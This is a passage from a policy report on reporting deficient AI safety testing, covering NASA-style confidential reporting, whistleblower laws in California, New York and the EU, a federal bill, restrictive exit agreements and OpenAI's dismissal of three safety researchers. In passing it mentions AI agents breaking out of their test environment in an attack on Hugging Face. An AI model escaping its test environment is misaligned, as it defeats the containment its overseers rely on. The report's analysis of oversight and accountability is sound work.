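Reports then increased sharply. The FAA told reporters it had received more than 120 whistleblower reports about Boeing in roughly the first five months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Boeing said submissions to its internal Speak Up program in January and February were more than 500% higher than a year earlier.

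Working conditions at Boeing can't have become twenty times worse in a few weeks, so many of these people had probably noticed problems earlier. Publicity may have convinced them that the FAA would finally act, or that Boeing would find it harder to retaliate under public scrutiny. It may also have led some to see an old annoyance as a safety problem, and several people may have reported the same thing. The increase suggests that the number of tips depends heavily on whether people expect a response, and that a year with few reports, such as 2023 with 11, is weak evidence that a company is following the rules.

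The MAX case shows that a regulator can have three reporting routes and still learn about a dangerous system from a crash. It doesn't show that tips are useless, because nobody knows how many other design problems insiders stopped by speaking up. A weak AI safety test may never cause a visible accident, so there may be no event to set off the late surge of tips.

### Who could host an AI version?

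NASA is well suited to running the aviation reporting system because it understands aviation but doesn't punish anyone in it. To avoid conflicts of interest, it bars its analysts from also working for the FAA, an airline or a similar organization. The host of an AI reporting system would need comparable independence. That would rule out the California Attorney General and the EU's AI Office, which enforce the testing laws. A nonprofit such as METR has the technical skill, but it relies on developers for access to their models, so some insiders might not trust it with a complaint about a developer.

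A technical agency without enforcement powers, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would be closer to NASA's position. It would need strong security, because a report about a weak biology test could reveal how to get dangerous answers from a model. It would also need the public's trust, which NASA has had 50 years to build. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a report's confidentiality.

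The host would also need to offer reporters something. A pilot reports an error to protect her license, but AI engineers don't need a license, and fines for deficient testing fall on the developer. Relief from government penalties therefore does little for engineers, who fear their employer instead.

NASA's smaller system for railroads may be a better model here. Railroads that join it sign agreements with the Federal Railroad Administration, and their workers can get protection from employer discipline as well as government penalties. An AI developer could promise not to discipline staff who report honest errors within ten days. But the companies with the most to hide could refuse to sign unless a law required them to.

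### A population large enough to hide in

Removing a name protects a person only if many others could have written the same report. NASA (2013) estimated that US aviation had about 1.14 million potential reporters, including more than 300,000 mechanics. Thousands of people could fit a report that a mechanic found a cracked bracket on a 737, but a report that an engineer gave testers the wrong version of a model in week six might describe only three people.

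The host could publish less detail, such as "a developer tested a version of its model that refused dangerous questions." That would help other companies check their own settings, but a regulator couldn't use it to identify the model. Aviation faces this trade-off less often because many airlines fly the same planes to the same airports. NASA can name an airport with confusing markings without revealing which airline's pilot reported them. An unreleased AI model usually belongs to a single company, so naming the model also identifies the company.

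A small population would also produce few reports. Aviation's 126,000 reports a year amount to about 11 for every 100 potential reporters, using the 2013 estimate. If 2,000 people at all the frontier developers and outside evaluators took part in safety tests, they would send about 220 reports a year at aviation's rate. At NASA's usual ratio, these would lead to less than one alert. The true figures could be very different, since an AI test might go wrong more often than a flight, but the host shouldn't expect to find trends in the data as NASA does.

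The cost wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of reports. NASA spends about $3 million a year on processing reports for each of its two systems, which is about $24 per aviation report but $750 for each of the 4,000 or so railroad reports. With 220 reports, the same budget would come to almost $14,000 each. That is still small next to the harm from a deficient test on a dangerous model, and a less busy host could spend more time on each report.

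Waiting longer before publishing would make the reports harder to trace. The host could combine a year's reports from all developers into one list of common testing errors, with no dates or model names. The list would be useless for stopping a release, but the industry could still learn from it.

### What people have proposed and built

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the closest detailed proposal. Developers would report test results, safety incidents and near misses to government bodies, and share information about risks with each other and with independent experts. Only developers that contribute would receive what the others share, which would give each company a reason to join.

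Two parts of the plan resemble NASA's system. The government or an intermediary could remove a developer's name before passing a report to its competitors, and a law could protect companies from liability for what they disclose. But the reports would come from companies rather than individuals, so a developer whose managers had chosen a weak test would itself decide whether to mention it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may misreport, deliberately or by accident, and suggest penalties and independent auditors to discourage this.

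Their plan also differs from NASA's system on who should know the names. Trusted government bodies would normally see which developer had sent a report, because they would be expected to respond. This makes sense for company reports, where the main worries are reputation and lawsuits, but for an individual engineer it would remove the protection that has made NASA's system work. They also warn that outsiders could sometimes guess the developer from the kind of test it ran.

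Existing services cover parts of the idea. The AI Incident Database contains thousands of reports of harm from AI systems, but it doesn't track near misses, so a botched test that hurt nobody wouldn't appear. In 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, began collecting anonymized reports of AI security incidents from organizations. Third Opinion, AIWI's anonymous question service, offers advice but not immunity, and doesn't send alerts to the industry.

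Healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have all developed reporting systems based on NASA's, and NASA (2021) has presented its model as one that other fields could adopt. No public service for the staff of frontier developers yet appears to combine a neutral host, a promise of confidentiality, protection from discipline for honest errors, and alerts to other companies. Following the airlines' example of forwarding reports, a few developers could begin by collecting accounts of botched tests from their staff, removing the names and sending them to a common host. This would at least let each company learn from the others' mistakes.

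## Legal protection for people who report AI developers

An engineer who fears her employer more than a government fine needs a law against retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, a lawsuit or other harm for reporting. California, New York and the European Union have such laws, and senators have proposed a federal one for AI. Whether these laws would protect her depends on where she works, what she reports, whom she tells and whether she is an employee or a contractor.

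### California's two laws

Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Under the reasonable-cause standard, the law protects an employee who had good reason to believe there was a violation, even if there wasn't one.

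Before SB 53 took effect, section 1102.5 did little to protect people who tested AI models, because skipping a safety test seldom broke any rule. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the section now equally protects any employee, from a recruiter to the head of safety, who reports a large developer for breaking its own framework (for example, by not running biology tests it promised), making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or failing to report a serious incident.

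SB 53 itself protects fewer people but lets them report more kinds of problems. It applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Reports can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

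It isn't clear who belongs to this group. LawAI notes that a critical safety incident can include the theft of a model, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or even just the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. The engineer who designs the biology tests is almost certainly covered, but the colleague who loads the model for testing may not be, even though he is the one who would know if the testers got the wrong version.

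The danger must also meet SB 53's high bar for catastrophic risk. A threat of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. LawAI adds that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs the model to carry out.

This requirement works poorly for reports of deficient testing. Suppose the developer's framework promised no particular biology test and the company ran a weak one. An engineer on the safety team may have no violation to report, so she needs reasonable cause to believe that the model is dangerous. The company never ran a proper test that could have given her that evidence.

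Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company has to send the reporter monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her. The law does not explicitly stop the company from trying to identify her.

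An employee who loses her job can sue. As under the aviation law AIR21, once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to justify firing her. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique of the federal bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), notes that California also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this.

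SB 53 adds a faster remedy by letting a judge order the company to keep a covered employee in her job while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe that it retaliated. The judge must consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Keeping her job could matter more than compensation to an engineer who would otherwise spend years looking for work in a small industry.

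California can fine developers up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation. That is one hundredth of the maximum fine for breaking a framework and at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue, so any real deterrent has to come from the employee's own lawsuit.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53, so insiders in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section is in some ways stronger than California's protections. It covers individual contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. According to LawAI, a threat of significant harm to one person can qualify.

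But section 740 usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, which warns the company and gives it a good idea of who sent the tip. The requirement doesn't apply if, for example, the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence or believes there is an imminent and serious danger. The RAISE Act also doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Someone who reports a skipped test in December 2026 can't say that the developer violated the act, so she would probably have to argue that skipping the test was dangerous.

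The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers the most people. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects employees, self-employed people, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which LawAI considers a serious gap in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

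A reporter in the EU needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it. Including such conduct could help people report weakened tests, since a developer that runs every expected test on a version of its model trained to refuse has arguably defeated the purpose of testing.

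Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker may report to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office without telling the company first. The Directive can also protect her for going public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In court, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The company must then prove that it had justified grounds for treating her that way.

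Each member state implements the Directive through its own law, so compensation and penalties vary. An engineer in San Francisco would also struggle to use Irish or French law against a Californian employer, even if her tip to the AI Office concerned a model on sale in Europe. Google DeepMind's staff in London fall outside the Directive because Britain has left the EU, though Britain has its own whistleblower law.

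| | California Labor Code 1102.5 | California SB 53 | New York Labor Law 740 | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any employee | Covered employees | Employees and individual contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others |
| What | Violations of law | Violations of SB 53, or catastrophic danger | Violations of law, or danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
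| To whom | Government agencies or managers | Attorney General, federal authorities or managers | Managers, then public bodies | Employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and sometimes the public |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, and a fine of up to $10,000 | Lawsuit, legal fees and a quick court order | Lawsuit, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages in the worst cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

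### A contractor finds a missing test

Suppose a self-employed biologist has a contract to help test a model during the ten weeks before its release. In week six she notices that a test promised in the developer's framework is no longer on the schedule. Her manager tells her the company dropped it to save time. She reports this to the authorities, and the developer cancels her contract.

In California, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects her, because both cover only employees. Her best option might be to argue that she was legally an employee. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of a developer's usual business, but the rule has many exceptions. She would also have to win this argument before a court considered her tip.

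New York law would cover her as a contractor. She has already raised the matter with her manager, which should satisfy the duty to tell the company first. From January 2027 she could report a violation of the RAISE Act, but before then she would need a reasonable belief that dropping the test endangered the public. In the EU, the Directive protects her as a self-employed person and counts early cancellation of a contract as retaliation.

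If she is the developer's employee, the answer changes most in California, where Section 1102.5 then protects her for reporting the broken framework, whether or not she is a covered employee. Her position in New York and the EU stays roughly the same.

The biologist might instead work for an outside evaluation organization. One California appeals court has held that section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations by third parties, so her own employer couldn't dismiss her for reporting the developer. But the developer could refuse to work with her or her organization again. In New York she might have no protection from either her employer or the developer, because section 740 concerns the practices of the reporter's own employer. The EU Directive is better here because it can also protect the organization the reporter works for.

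| Her position | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed contractor | None, unless a court treats her as an employee | Yes, for danger now and for RAISE violations from 2027 | Yes |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Against her own employer only | Doubtful | Yes, and possibly for her organization too |
| The developer's employee | Yes | Same as a contractor | Yes |

California has begun to regulate outside evaluators, but this only partly addresses the problem. The September 2026 law on certifying them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires certified organizations to be independent of the developers they assess and forbids them to accept fees that depend on the result. But it doesn't ban retaliation against these organizations or their staff. Developers also don't have to hire a certified organization, and they can replace an evaluator whose criticism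 they dislike.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported was true.

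Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose an employee had realized beforehand that OpenAI's agents could break out of their test environment, and had warned a government body. Current law might not protect her, because it is unclear whether the company had broken any rule, and the danger may not have been severe enough to count as catastrophic under California law. The bill would protect her if the danger was substantial and specific and OpenAI had failed to deal with it.

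Complaints of retaliation would go to the Labor Department under the same procedure as AIR21. Unlike an AIR21 complainant, an AI whistleblower could take the case to federal court for a jury trial if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill would not pay whistleblowers for useful tips.

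The bill wouldn't protect the biologist just for reporting that a developer dropped a promised test. Dropping the test breaks the developer's SB 53 framework, but SB 53 is a state law, and the bill covers reports of lawbreaking only when the law is federal. She would again have to show that she reasonably believed there was a danger. The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the reporter for work, so it wouldn't stop a developer from retaliating against an outside evaluator's staff.

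Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. An undated press release from his office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill. In June 2026 it was still with a Senate committee, according to *S. 1792* (2026) on the bill tracker Legisletter. That month, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation.

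In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve these proposals. Lau and colleagues report that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

### Agreements that keep people quiet

A company can discourage tips without dismissing anyone. In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the unapproved Bing trials, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After news reports about the terms, OpenAI backed down and he kept his equity.

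An agreement can keep employees silent even if no court would enforce it, because most don't want to gamble on the outcome of a lawsuit. A promise not to criticize a company in public may not legally prevent a confidential tip to a regulator, but someone who has just left her job might not know that or want to pay a lawyer to find out. Equity makes the threat more effective because the company can withhold her shares, and she then has to sue to get them.

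In July 2024, OpenAI insiders alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's staff agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that its exit papers no longer banned criticism of the company.

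The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Gitau and colleagues note that a restrictive agreement can break this rule even if it never stopped anyone from doing so. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement that threatened staff with discipline for discussing internal investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had kept from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up SEC whistleblower awards.

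However, Rule 21F-17 only protects communication with the SEC, so it doesn't cover a tip to California's Attorney General about a biology test. California law partly fills this gap. Section 1102.5 bars employers from having policies that prevent employees from reporting violations to the government, and SB 53 bars developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Neither law helps the self-employed biologist, whose contract might forbid her to discuss the tests with anyone.

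The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees and contractors from liability under trade secret law if they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't stop a developer from ending a contractor's work, and the developer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

The federal bill would prevent companies from using contracts to remove its protections. Senator Chris Coons's office argues in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that restrictive exit and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the government. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to ban the agreements themselves, as Rule 21F-17 does, because an employee who believes a contract forbids her from reporting may never learn that it is unenforceable.

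### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

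The researchers denied wrongdoing in an October 8 open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

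Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no more details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

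OpenAI rejected this account the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not explain what the researchers had shared.

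Without that fact, it is difficult to judge who is right. If one of them gave an outsider details that could help someone steal a model, many careful employers would also have dismissed that person. If they were dismissed for answering METR's questions about the attack too frankly, everyone who deals with an outside evaluator would have reason to be more guarded. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee can break a real rule and still lose her job because managers disliked what she said.

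### Would talking to METR count as protected reporting?

An employee who reports deficient safety testing to an outside evaluator such as METR probably wouldn't be protected. California's Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and METR is a private nonprofit. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, and neither the federal bill nor New York's law covers reports to them. In the EU, a report to METR would at best count as a public disclosure, which the Whistleblower Directive protects only under strict conditions.

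To qualify for protection in California, Korbak would also have had to tell METR something he reasonably believed revealed a violation or a catastrophic danger. Explaining how the agents broke out might not meet that standard, even if his answers embarrassed the company.

Korbak talked to METR as part of his job, which shouldn't matter in California but could elsewhere. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that a safety researcher who raises a concern is doing her job, and so isn't a whistleblower. California's Section 1102.5 rules out this argument because it protects disclosures whether or not they are part of the employee's duties. That rule would have helped Korbak if he had given the same information to the Attorney General.

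The researchers would have a stronger case if they had also complained to a manager that OpenAI was breaking its framework. They would then need to show that this complaint contributed to their dismissals. Section 1102.5 also applies when an employer retaliates because it believes an employee has gone to the government or may do so. There is no public evidence that the researchers made such a complaint or that OpenAI acted on such a belief. Their open letter can't have been the reason for the dismissals because they wrote it afterwards.

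An outside evaluator who is already examining the company may be best able to understand a problem and get it fixed quickly, but the law protects safety staff only if they report it to an official, who may know much less. Developers could fix this by promising in their SB 53 frameworks that staff may speak freely to outside evaluators. A large developer that punished someone for doing so would then violate its own framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

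### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want to strengthen it. They would extend it to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect anyone given access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement. Both changes would help the biologist. A third change would protect people who report a danger, regardless of how the company responded to it. As the bill stands, a developer could hold two meetings about a weak test, call that an appropriate response and argue that the engineer who reported it has no protection.

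They also want the bill to state that lost equity counts as lost pay, which courts have not settled. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of equity isn't damage to property, but this clause seems to concern the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk rather than what a dismissed employee can claim.

The earlier example of the engineer shows how much equity could matter. She faced a 50% chance of losing $600,000 in equity, $400,000 in pay and standing worth $200,000, and her expected gain from reporting was $350,000. If the bill doubled only her lost pay, she would receive $800,000 for winning a retaliation case, and she would need a better than 62% chance of winning for reporting to make sense. If it also doubled her lost equity, she would receive $2 million, and a chance of just over 25% would be enough. In about one in five AIR21 cases, OSHA upheld the complaint or the parties settled. These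 figures don't account for the years she might wait for the money.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $200 million per violation, compared with $10,000 in California today. The developer would risk far more by punishing the engineer than by weakening the test she reported. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible and let whistleblowers on work visas stay in the country while their cases continue.

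The critics disagree about whether to protect people who take tips to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect people who go public after official channels have failed, or when a danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote that proposal, advise against such protection in a separate guide because they consider it unprecedented in the United States. Federal employees already have some protection for public disclosures, so that claim is too strong, but the protection would be new at most private companies.

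### The case for narrower protection

Restricting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees should improve the quality of those reports. LawAI acknowledges that these employees are likely to be the people best placed to assess such a risk. An engineer who works on billing, for example, might misunderstand an alarming test result that a biologist could quickly explain.

Unfounded claims are a particular worry because some AI staff believe their employers' products could kill everyone, so almost any release might look dangerous to them. A law that protected every such warning could make it hard to discipline an employee who keeps raising an objection the company has already considered. An employee who expects to lose her job might also send a weak tip so that the 90-day presumption applies to her.

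The existing standards address much of this. A reported danger has to be specific, so a general belief that AI is too risky shouldn't qualify. An employer with good records can also show that it had planned a dismissal before the tip. A report of a skipped test is easier to check than a prediction of catastrophe, so the case for a narrow law is weaker for reports of violations than for reports of dangers. California draws roughly this line among employees.

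Leaks are a more serious concern. A leaked report on a weak biology test could reveal how to get dangerous answers from the model, and one on security could help a thief. SB 53 limits what officials can do with the information. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government. The federal bill would protect people who report to any member of Congress, whose office may be much less secure.

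But this is only an argument for limiting who receives tips. If California protected contractors who report to the Attorney General, any secrets they disclosed would go to the same office that already receives them from employees.

Protecting outside evaluators who report developers could reduce the evaluators' access. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and a company that fears tips might restrict it or choose a more compliant organization. The evaluators could then be unable to see the tests that the law meant them to report. This risk would be smaller if the law required outside testing, because a developer could no longer keep every evaluator out.

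## From a tip to a proven violation

Suppose the engineer takes the risk and reports in week six that outside testers received the wrong version of the model. Officials then have to turn her account into evidence that would hold up if a wealthy company challenged it, and a true tip can fail at any stage of that process. They first record the tip and check that it concerns a law they enforce, then decide whether it deserves an investigation, a step called triage. If it does, they question her, demand records from the developer and have technical staff check those records or rerun the test before they decide whether the developer broke the law.

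### The EU's anonymous inbox

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel for AI insiders in late November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI, though AIWI isn't neutral because it gave limited advice on the channel's policies. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the channel, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). People outside Europe can use it too, but EU law probably wouldn't protect their jobs.

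According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the engineer can upload documents without giving her name, then return to a secure inbox to follow her report's progress and answer officials' questions while remaining anonymous. If she writes that the testers received "the wrong version", an official can ask her which file they received, which wouldn't be possible with an anonymous letter. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it gives a third party anything that identifies her.

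The Office's deadlines for confirming receipt and giving feedback are close to those in the Whistleblower Directive. It also promises to decide within fourteen working days whether the case falls within its powers. The engineer's tip arrives about four weeks before release. If the Office took all fourteen days to decide, it would have about six working days left to investigate before release.

Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By the fall, its AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford,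 who helps with model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

A tip before release raises a legal problem, however. The same New York Times article says the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, which made it unclear whether regulators could act on the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could argue that a weak test breaks no rule until the model is on the market. The AI Office could still ask questions in week eight and say it would object to a release that relied on that test.

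### California's two offices

In California, the Attorney General takes whistleblowers' tips and is the only official who can sue over a violation of SB 53, while the Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives developers' incident reports and their summaries of internal risks.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, that hotline takes calls about possible violations of any state or federal law, as well as company directors' breaches of their duties to shareholders. A tip about a weak biology test could therefore arrive among calls about unrelated matters such as unpaid wages, and whoever answers has to recognize its importance.

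OES must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Its online portal, on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts incident reports and risk summaries and doesn't mention whistleblowers. LawAI finds it unusual to separate incident reporting from whistleblowing, although employees can report a violation of the law to OES because it is a government agency. LawAI also notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law. Both offices need specialist expertise.

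| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Takes reports of deficient model tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the developer | Yes | Yes |
| AI Office complaint tool | Anyone | No | No |
| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on another company's model | No | Yes |
| California Attorney General's hotline | Anyone with information | SB 53 doesn't guarantee it | Yes |
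| OES portal | Developers and the public | Confidential | Only if the test is part of a reportable incident |

The second row shows a limit on what outsiders can do in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* covers those duties, but a watchdog group that spots a contradiction in a system card isn't a downstream provider.

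California protects a source's identity less thoroughly than the AI Office promises to. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality in the state's own channels. The older law that created the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during their initial review. SB 53 also lists risks the Attorney General must consider before passing a report to other parts of government, but the list doesn't include the risk to the employee's confidentiality.

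Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of tips yet. The Attorney General's first yearly summary of covered employees' reports and a separate OES summary of safety incidents are both due in 2027. A tip from the colleague who loaded the wrong version might not appear in either, because he may not be a covered employee.

California doesn't seem to have said how many people handle these tips either. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of information about AI incidents among the design choices the state makes in implementing SB 53. Michael Chen, who helped write their study, now works at OES, so the office has at least one person who knows the subject well.

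### What makes a tip credible

An official might receive two tips. The first warns that a developer is cutting corners on biology and that people will die. The second names a model and gives the date outside testers received its customer version. The writer of the second tip says she prepared the helpful-only version herself and that her manager told her in a message not to send it.

The first tip may be true, but it gives the official nowhere to start investigating. With the second, the official can look up what the company promised in its framework and what it reported about the testing in its system card, without alerting anyone at the company. If the company promised to test a version of the model without refusals, the tip already describes a specific violation.

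First-hand knowledge is valuable because the source can answer follow-up questions. In at least 90% of the cases Beri and Baker collected, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. However, all of those reports succeeded, and vaguer ones may have failed. Second-hand information can also be right, as Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the Bing trials was.

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in the same study had taken part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who set up a weak test may be the best witness to it, but she also has a reason to blame her manager. An official can use the developer's files to confirm her account of the settings, and should check her account of who gave the order separately.

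Documents help support a tip, but they can expose the whistleblower if the developer records who opens or copies them. They are also easier to fake now that an AI model can produce a convincing test log in seconds. It may be safer for the whistleblower to say where the original is kept so that officials can demand it from the developer.

### How often would a tip be right?

Even a careful office will investigate some mistaken tips. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 5% of assessments are deficient, and a tip follows 30% of the deficient assessments and 2% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 assessments, the 50 deficient ones produce 15 tips and the 950 sound ones produce 19. A tip is therefore right in 15 cases out of 34, or about 44% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same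 result:

P(deficient | tip) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.44

Now suppose the government offers awards, which raise the two rates to 50% and 10%. The deficient assessments produce 25 tips instead of 15, but the sound ones produce 95. More deficiencies are reported, but only about 21% of the tips are correct.

Whether the awards are worthwhile then depends on how many tips the office can investigate. If it has the staff for 34, it can cover every tip in the first case and find up to 15 deficient tests. In the second case, a random 34 of the 120 tips would include only about seven correct ones, so the awards would make detection worse. A quick first screening could reverse that result. The last column of the table assumes that screening keeps 80% of the correct tips and removes 80% of the mistaken ones.

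| Per 1,000 assessments | No awards | Awards | Awards and screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tips | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Mistaken tips | 19 | 95 | 19 |
| Total to investigate | 34 | 120 | 39 |
| Share that are correct | 44% | 21% | 51% |

With screening, the office finds five more deficient tests than it would without awards and opens only five more investigations. The assumed rise in mistaken tips may also be too high, since studies of False Claims Act suits found that larger rewards didn't weaken the average claim. But that finding may not apply to tips, because someone who sues under the Act needs a lawyer willing to take the case, while anyone can send a tip, and in one year two people sent almost half of the tips the SEC received.

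A second tip can raise the probability of a deficiency to 92%, if the two people report independently and at the original rates. At those rates, a tip is 15 times as likely after a deficient assessment as after a sound one, so each tip multiplies the odds of a deficiency by 15. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 15 to 19 after one tip, and reach 225 to 19 after a second. Two engineers who heard the same rumor should count as one source, so officials need to ask how each person learned what they know.

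The absence of a tip is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability of a deficient assessment from 5% to 3.6%, because most deficient assessments in this example never lead to a tip.

### Does protection encourage false reports?

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) studied this question in *Whistleblower Protection*, using a game-theory model and a laboratory experiment. An employer could break the law, an employee could report a violation, truthfully or falsely, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Because the law protected whistleblowers from being fired, unproductive employees at risk of dismissal could make a false report to keep their jobs.

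The experiment compared two kinds of protection. Belief-based protection, which is easier to get, depends on whether the employee had reason to believe a violation occurred. Fact-based protection requires evidence that it did. Belief-based protection led to more reports, both truthful and fraudulent. The fraudulent reports made investigating less worthwhile for prosecutors, so the law deterred employers less. These problems were smaller under fact-based protection.

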